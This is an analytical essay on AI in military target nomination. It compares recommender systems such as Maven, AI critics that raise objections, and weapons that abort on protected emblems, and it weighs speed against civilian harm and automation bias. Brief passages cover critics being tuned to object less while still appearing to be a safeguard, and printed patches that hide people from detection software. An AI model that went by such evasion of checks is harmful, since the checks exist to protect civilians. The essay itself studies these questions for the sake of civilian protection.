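An unnamed official quoted by CSIS said that language models had made targeting another five times faster. Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day* reports this as an increase from 1,000 targets a day to 5,000. If that is right, 5,000 a day is what the system could do, not the rate in Iran. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

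Cooper also said that AI tools could turn work that took "hours and sometimes even days into seconds", as DefenseScoop reported in March 2026. He did not name the tools or say which parts of targeting became faster. Maven has almost certainly saved a lot of time, but none of these figures measures the time from starting a nomination to finishing its review.

### When a delay matters

For a deliberate target, half an hour rarely matters. Staff may prepare a building as a target months before an attack, and the old storehouse had been on the list that long. Defense One (2023) reports that approval can take days or weeks if it has to come from the Joint Staff, the defense secretary or the president. Saving 25 minutes on the nomination would shorten a one-week approval by about a quarter of 1%.

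Having people generate nominations, then, mainly requires more staff. Using the invented times, having people prepare all 13,000 targets in Iran would have taken about 5,400 more hours than having them review a recommender's proposals. Over 38 days, that is about 18 extra analysts working eight hours a day. If preparing a nomination took five hours, it would be about 210 extra analysts. That is a serious demand on staff, but far fewer people than worked in the Iraq targeting cell, and staff could have done much of the work before the war.

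Fleeting targets are different. Suppose a mobile missile launcher stays in one place for 20 minutes on average and is equally likely to leave at any moment. The chance that it is still there after t minutes is e^(−t/20). With the same preparation times as before, the chances are:

| How staff prepare the nomination | Without a critic | With a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst reviews a recommender's proposal | 78% | 69% |
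| Analyst prepares it alone | 22% | 20% |

The critic lowers the chance of hitting the launcher in time by a few percentage points, while preparing the nomination by hand lowers it by far more. If the launcher escapes, it may fire on troops or a city, so a delay can also lead to deaths.

The table probably exaggerates how long people take to generate a nomination, because nobody would spend 30 minutes building a folder on a launcher that was about to drive off. A crew that recognised the launcher on video might prepare a nomination in two minutes. The critic could also run while the crew tracked the launcher and chose a weapon, so only an objection would delay the attack.

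Some commanders want to act faster than that. Breaking Defense quoted General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, as saying that army experiments had cut the time from detecting a target to opening fire to less than 20 seconds. He thought that tens of minutes had probably been acceptable against Iraq but would not be against Russia or China. Adding even a one-minute check to a 20-second process would make it take four times as long. A computer could still compare coordinates with a no-strike list, since that takes almost no time.

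But staff may have more time than they think. The team that killed ten civilians in Kabul had followed the car for about eight hours. Although this was dynamic targeting, there was plenty of time for someone to spend 15 minutes arguing that the driver was an aid worker.

### Faster nominations still have to wait for review

Speeding up nomination gets targets to a commander sooner only if the later reviewers can keep up. Suppose a team of analysts produces 8 nominations an hour by hand, and a lawyer who spends 6 minutes on each can review 10 an hour. If the team switched to reviewing a recommender's proposals, it would produce about 34 an hour, based on the invented times.

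The lawyer would still finish only 10 an hour, so output would rise by a quarter even though the analysts were working four times as fast. After an eight-hour shift, about 190 nominations would be waiting, and the lawyer would need another 19 hours to clear them.

There is little direct evidence of this happening with Maven, because the public figures don't show how long nominations wait for lawyers or commanders. But the organisers of one Scarlet Dragon exercise treated approval as a bottleneck. Defense One reported in 2023 that getting a decision from the most senior officials could involve printing documents in secure locations and preparing slides to send to the United States. The organisers tried to send those officials live targeting data instead.

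That speed could make an attack safer as well as faster, because the person approving it would see the target live and could notice civilians who had just arrived. The speed would not help much with the clinic if the picture showed only a roof.

AI could also free analysts to check more carefully. Jewish World Review quotes a Central Command spokesperson saying that AI did the initial screening of data in the Iran campaign so that analysts could concentrate on verification. That would be a good use of the time saved, but the reports about Minab suggest that staff do not always use it that way.

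The backlog also puts pressure on the reviewers. An organisation could hire more lawyers, or it could hold back nominations until the lawyer was ready for them, but that would lose most of the speed. If it did neither and expected the lawyer to keep pace with 34 nominations an hour, each nomination would get less than two minutes of review.

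## Which design suits target nomination

A lawyer with less than two minutes for each nomination can do little more than accept or refuse what is on the screen. The decision then depends mostly on how people and software produced the nomination, and on whether anyone has already argued against it. Four arrangements are worth comparing:

- **Approval.** A machine nominates a target and a person approves it.
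- **Critique.** A person nominates and a machine critiques.
- **Review with a critic.** A machine nominates, a person reviews the nomination, and a separate critic raises objections.
- **Objection only.** A critic may argue against a strike but never for one.

An objection-only critic could be added to any of the other three arrangements, because limiting what the critic may argue doesn't determine who nominates targets. The table shows how each arrangement would handle the clinic that the records still list as a storehouse.

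| Arrangement | Error it can catch | Error it adds | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Analysts overlook a real military site | The machine proposes the clinic and a busy person accepts it | Correct, current records of every site |
| Critique | An analyst proposes the clinic without noticing how old the record is | False alerts about real stores, and silence that the analyst takes as clearance | The analyst's evidence, its dates, and a source the analyst did not use |
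| Review with a critic | The machine proposes the clinic and the reviewer misses the mistake | The reviewer leaves the checking to the critic | Everything above, with the critic's sources separate from the recommender's |
| Objection only | Anyone proposes the clinic despite a sign of protection, such as a red crescent on the roof | Staff delay or drop a strike on a real threat | Lists of protected sites, recent images and information about where civilians are |

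### A machine nominates and a person approves

Military supporters of machine nomination argue that no staff could search by hand all the live data that Maven combines. This is a good argument for a recommender, because a critic only evaluates proposed targets and would not find a missile launcher that nobody has noticed.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a case in which the software found something people had missed. In 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle nearby, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor told NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home, a claim the US military rejected. If he was telling the truth, Maven correctly detected a vehicle but people misidentified the men in it, an error that finding more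 objects does not prevent.

In the clinic case, the approver would see a label and coordinates that agree. Approvers often accept a bad proposal even when they could have seen that it was wrong. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a 1992 flight-simulator study in which an automated checklist directed pilots to shut down the wrong engine. Three-quarters of them did, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist.

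Jovchevski and colleagues also discuss Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza to list potential targets. According to press reports, analysts often approved its targets with minimal scrutiny, sometimes within seconds. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if the analysts had no time to verify anything, their errors came from wrongful use of the software rather than automation bias, so training them to resist that bias wouldn't help while they had only seconds to decide.

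Guyot and Moyes (2026), in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, want states to stop using AI as a basis for target recommendations until international rules exist. They write for Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons and civilian harm. During a halt, states would lose whatever the software would find that people would miss. The proposed wording would still allow a critic that only flagged objections to strikes, but probably not a comparative critic that listed targets analysts had left out.

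### A person nominates and a machine critiques

The Tomahawk project shows how designers might keep some of the benefit of automated search. Cummings and Guerlain mapped each step in the decision to redirect a missile, and asked what an operator would fail to learn if the computer went directly to an answer. They automated only the steps that followed fixed rules, such as checking that a missile had enough fuel, and left the choice of missile to the operator. They planned to reconsider including a ranking after seeing how people used the prototype.

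In target nomination, software could similarly collect the records, photographs and dates for an area, and leave the analyst to say which buildings are targets and why. But the work is harder to divide than it was for missiles, because no rule as definite as "enough fuel" determines which buildings might be military. When software selects what an analyst sees, part of the judgement has already been made. In the emergency-landing experiment, even red highlights steered pilots away from a good airport.

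An analyst who has just written out the reasons for nominating the clinic should find it fairly easy to see which reasons an objection affects, whether the objection is about the age of the record or the health ministry's list.

The arrangement depends on a critic that objects when it should, and the people who run it will be tempted to make it object less often. OpenAI's developers did this with their code reviewer so that programmers would keep using it. A targeting staff would have the same reason and a worse one, because a critic that rarely objects lets more nominations through while still looking like a safeguard.

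Regular testing could expose this. Staff could run 50 mock nominations of known clinics and schools through a copy of the critic. If it objected to 45, its catch rate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 78% to 97%. The test would mean little unless some of the 50 had out-of-date records, since those are the hard cases. It would be safer if someone outside the unit that wants the strikes set the threshold and saw the results.

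### A separate critic checks the machine's nomination

Philosophers of technology have proposed two kinds of software for questioning a machine's recommendation. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp call one kind a defeater in *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong*. An undercutting defeater is information that the system is unreliable in a specific case, and a rebutting defeater is independent information that the system's output is wrong. For the clinic, the age of the record would be an undercutting defeater, and the ministry's list would be a rebutting one.

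The other kind is a reflection machine, which asks the user questions instead of supplying answers. *Reflection machines*, by Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues, proposes it for doctors who use decision-support software. In target nomination, it might ask an analyst what else could explain the trucks at the storehouse, or who last saw inside the building.

Jovchevski and colleagues recommend both for high-stakes decisions, including those about using force. They worry most about people who see evidence against the machine's answer but follow the machine anyway because it has usually been right. An analyst who had read the ministry's list and still approved the strike would be doing this. They argue that such an analyst cannot properly justify the attack, because the system's general reliability is not a reason to think that this particular building is a lawful target.

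They prefer rebutting defeaters for countering automation bias because these show the user contrary evidence. That makes sense when the system has such evidence. But if nobody has connected the ministry's list to the system, it can warn only that the record is old. Undercutting defeaters like this warning may therefore matter more for target nomination.

One objection is that people might defer to a reflection machine just as they defer to a recommender. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that the risk is smaller because the machine asks questions rather than stating facts. This is only partly convincing, because a question can also steer the person answering it. An analyst who has to explain why the building has a guard will think about soldiers, even though clinics also have guards.

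They concede more to other objections. Reflection takes time, so they do not recommend it where people must decide within seconds. Too many defeaters could overload operators, who might then ignore them. Answering the questions could also become a formality, as it has for many doctors who must give reasons for overriding drug alerts. To prevent this, they propose software that responds to the substance of an answer with follow-up questions the user can't predict, but they acknowledge that a person and a language model might gradually adapt to each other until the questions stopped being challenging. Their case is a philosophical argument and does not include a trial with military staff.

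#### False reassurance

Adding a critic can even let more mistakes through, if the reviewer relaxes. Let v be the share of wrong nominations that a reviewer catches alone, s the share that the critic catches, and v′ the share that the reviewer still catches among those the critic passes. If staff act on every correct objection, the critic reduces the number of wrong nominations that get through only when

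(1 − s)(1 − v′) < 1 − v

Suppose a machine nominates 20 protected sites by mistake.

| Who checks | Protected sites that get through |
|---|---|
| Reviewer alone, catching half | 10 |
| Reviewer who still catches half, with a critic that catches 40% | 6 |
| Same critic, with a reviewer who catches only 10% of what it passes | 10.8 |

The reviewer must still catch at least a sixth of the mistakes this critic misses, or the unit would be better off without the critic. The figures are invented, but a critic could well make reviewers less careful, since people in one experiment searched images less thoroughly when they expected software to check the images afterwards. Hiding the critic's output until the reviewer has recorded a judgement would help, though the reviewer would still know that a check was coming.

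#### Shared data

The critic's 40% also depends on the critic having different information. The International Committee of the Red Cross warns in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* that when several decision-support systems feed into one process, an error in one can spread through all the planning that follows.

The trend towards a single platform could make it harder to keep the critic independent of the recommender. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. A single platform saves work, and the older systems may have relied on the same databases anyway. But if the recommender and the critic both use its data, somebody has to make sure the critic also has its own sources. The ICRC suggests searching open sources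 online for signs of civilians in cities, and AI could help with that. A local news story about the clinic's opening would be more useful than another model's assessment of the record.

#### Blurred responsibility

If the clinic is attacked anyway, the reviewer can blame the recommender for proposing it and the critic for not objecting. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, uses "moral buffer" for the distance that a computer interface can put between people and the harm they do. People tend to feel less responsible when they work in groups, and Cummings thinks they may treat the computer as another member of the group. A reviewer working with a recommender and a critic may therefore feel less responsible than an analyst working alone.

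Cummings suggests involving as few people as possible in each decision and holding them accountable. In a 2000 experiment by Skitka and colleagues, accountability reduced errors of omission and commission only when people were held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Those held accountable for a different part of the task, keeping a symbol on its target, made more errors. Judging analysts by how many nominations they produce might therefore make them worse at checking. One named officer could be held accountable for answering each objection with a written reason, and for whether those answers turn out to be right.

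### A critic that may argue only against a strike

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, make the most developed proposal for a one-sided critic. They want weapons to carry what they call minimally-just AI, which never selects a target but can stop an attack on one that people have chosen in the usual way. The weapon aborts the attack, and records why, if its sensors detect an unexpected protected symbol or a sign of surrender, or if its stored list shows a hospital or school at the site.

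They contrast this with roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", which would evaluate proposed attacks against the laws of war, including whether expected civilian harm is proportionate. This evaluation requires complex reasoning about conflicting interests and leaves many opportunities for fatal error. Recognising a red cross is much simpler, and software that can only abort attacks also cannot start one by mistake.

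Unlike most critics, their system can stop an attack without human approval. It also acts very late, when the only remaining evidence may be what the weapon's sensors can detect. The missile might turn away if the clinic had a red crescent on its roof, but if the staff had just moved in and painted nothing, it would hit the building unless someone had put the site on the stored list.

An enemy could also paint a red cross on an ammunition store. Galliott and Scholz answer that this is a war crime, that the Red Cross could help to identify false markings, and that the weapon would respond only to protected objects that planners had not expected. Planners who knew the marking was false could therefore still attack. But if they wrongly dismissed a real emblem as a trick, the weapon would not respond to it either.

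They are also fairly confident that nobody could reliably hide an emblem from the software with a carefully designed pattern, citing research in which altered stop signs fooled software that classified cropped images but not software that searched whole scenes. That confidence is now outdated, because in 2019 researchers used a printed patch to hide people from software that searches whole scenes.

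#### Adding the same check earlier

An objection raised during nomination leaves more time to investigate than one raised in flight. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* calls for pass/fail tests to ensure that targeting algorithms do not recommend strikes where protected emblems are present. This would put the critic's rule inside the recommender. According to the article, recommenders may need this rule because aid work can look military. Aid workers often travel in convoys of armoured vehicles, keep supplies in guarded compounds and talk regularly to armed groups. Many also use their own logos, which software would miss if it detected only the red cross, red crescent and red crystal.

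The ICRC suggests that software could also track civilians and warn forces of their presence. It insists that such output should never be the only basis for a legal judgement, and recommends "tactical patience", or deliberately slowing down at some points to leave time for thought. A critiquing system that only raises objections could give forces a reason to slow down.

Such a critic could also check for harm beyond the target. ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) points out that a power cut can stop water pumps and hospital equipment, and that the law requires planners to take such indirect effects into account. A critic might warn that destroying a substation would cut off power to the clinic, but it would need data on which buildings depend on which power lines, which is much harder to get than the clinic's location.

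Planners might reduce all this to a risk score. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) warns that over-reliance on computer models could displace the qualitative judgement that proportionality requires. An objection that is stated in words and cites its source leaves more of that judgement to people than a score does.

#### The harm from missed threats

A critic that argues only against strikes leaves out the people who may die if an attack does not happen. Let q be the probability that an objection is right, H the harm from attacking a protected site, and T the harm from holding back when the target is real. Holding back is better when

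qH > (1 − q)T, or q > T / (H + T)

If the target is a storehouse that will still be there tomorrow, T might be 1 and H 100. An objection with just over a 1% chance of being right is enough to justify a day's delay. If the target is a launcher about to fire on a city, T might be 100, the same as H, and the objection would have to be more likely right than wrong to justify a delay. A one-sided critic can help to estimate q, but T has to come from another source.

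In target nomination, someone has usually argued for the strike already, because the nomination is itself an argument for it. The law also favors not striking when there is doubt. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified, forces that are unsure whether a school or a home is in military use must presume that it is not. A critic that argues only against strikes would therefore balance the process more than bias it, as long as the person deciding hears both sides.

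If a critic must always argue against a strike, the fact that it objects conveys no information. A language model can argue fluently against attacking almost any target. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research in which people assigned to play devil's advocate argued weakly for points they did not believe, and an experiment in which a language model in that role improved group decisions under the right conditions. The groups in that experiment were predicting risks, not choosing targets. A safer design would let the critic stay silent when it has no evidence and require a source for each objection.

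### What is known about systems in use

Recommenders are far better documented than critics. More than 100,000 personnel use the Maven Smart System, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October. Neither fact shows how many people use it to choose targets, because the software has many other uses. Britain has set aside more than £1 billion for a Digital Targeting Web to connect sensors and weapons and speed up decisions. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) says the organisation has documented automated tools that Israel used in Gaza, including some with AI.

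There is no clear public example of a military using an AI critic to argue against nominations. The closest examples are the reported alerts about old intelligence before the Minab strike, and the computerised estimates of civilian casualties that the ICRC says some states use. Just Security reports that the Pentagon does not specifically require targeting algorithms to recognise aid workers. Classified systems may do more.

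There is also no good public evidence about whether machine nomination makes targeting more accurate. Shabibi found no sign that Maven reduced civilian harm after it arrived in Somalia in December 2017, and reported that harm rose. But the number of strikes that used Maven is classified, and the United States had loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia earlier that year, so the increase can't be attributed to the software.

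Commentators also disagree about AI's part in the Minab strike. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* describes an internal American report that blamed human error and not the technology, but argues that the two are hard to separate when software shapes how people process intelligence. An article in Lawfare blames the Pentagon's process for selecting targets, whether or not it used AI. The second view is more useful for choosing a design, because the remedy was a later check against newer information, and someone to act on the result, whether a person or software first mistook the school for part of a base.

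Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) puts the burden on states to show, in a way others can verify, that their use of AI complies with the law. That would mean publishing how often a recommender proposes protected sites, or how many such sites a critic misses and how often staff override its objections.

### Which conditions favour each arrangement

No experiment has compared these four arrangements on target nomination, so the choice has to rest on evidence from other tasks. It also depends on how reliable the software is, whether the checks use independent data, how much time there is, and whether a person can produce a first answer.

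| Situation | Arrangement that fits best |
|---|---|
| A building, with days or weeks to prepare | A person nominates and a critic objects, using at least one separate source |
| More images than people could search | A machine finds candidates, a person reviews each one, and a critic with separate data objects |
| A launcher in view that may leave within minutes | A person nominates from the video, and software checks the protected lists at once |
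| An incoming missile, with seconds to respond | A machine recommends and a person approves or vetoes, if tests under realistic conditions justify it |

The case for having a person nominate buildings is strong. Analysts can do the work, the extra half hour rarely matters, and nominating keeps up the skill they need to judge the machine's objections. The main drawback is that it takes more staff. A commander who can't find enough analysts might let a machine propose ordinary military sites and have people nominate targets in towns, where more of the old records will be wrong in ways that kill civilians.

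When there is too much data for people to search unaided, asking a person to nominate targets first would mean missing most of it. If the machine nominates first instead, its proposals need a critic with its own sources, and the reviewer needs enough time to disagree. If either is missing, the process is little better than simply approving the machine's proposals. A unit could reduce this risk by slowing the recommender to the pace of its reviewers, although it would lose much of the speed that justified using the software.

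Approval alone makes sense only when there is no time for anything else, and even then it can fail badly. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, according to Cummings, and the system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that language models will always have some margin of error. People make errors too, so the important measure is how often the software is wrong about clinics, schools and homes. A high average score on tanks and airfields is weak evidence that this error rate is low.

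Every arrangement in the table should include a check against protected lists that can only raise objections, because it takes almost no time and doesn't require a first answer from anyone. The check would not have saved the clinic while the ministry's list remained outside the system. People who talk to ministries and aid groups should get that list into the system, which would improve all four arrangements.
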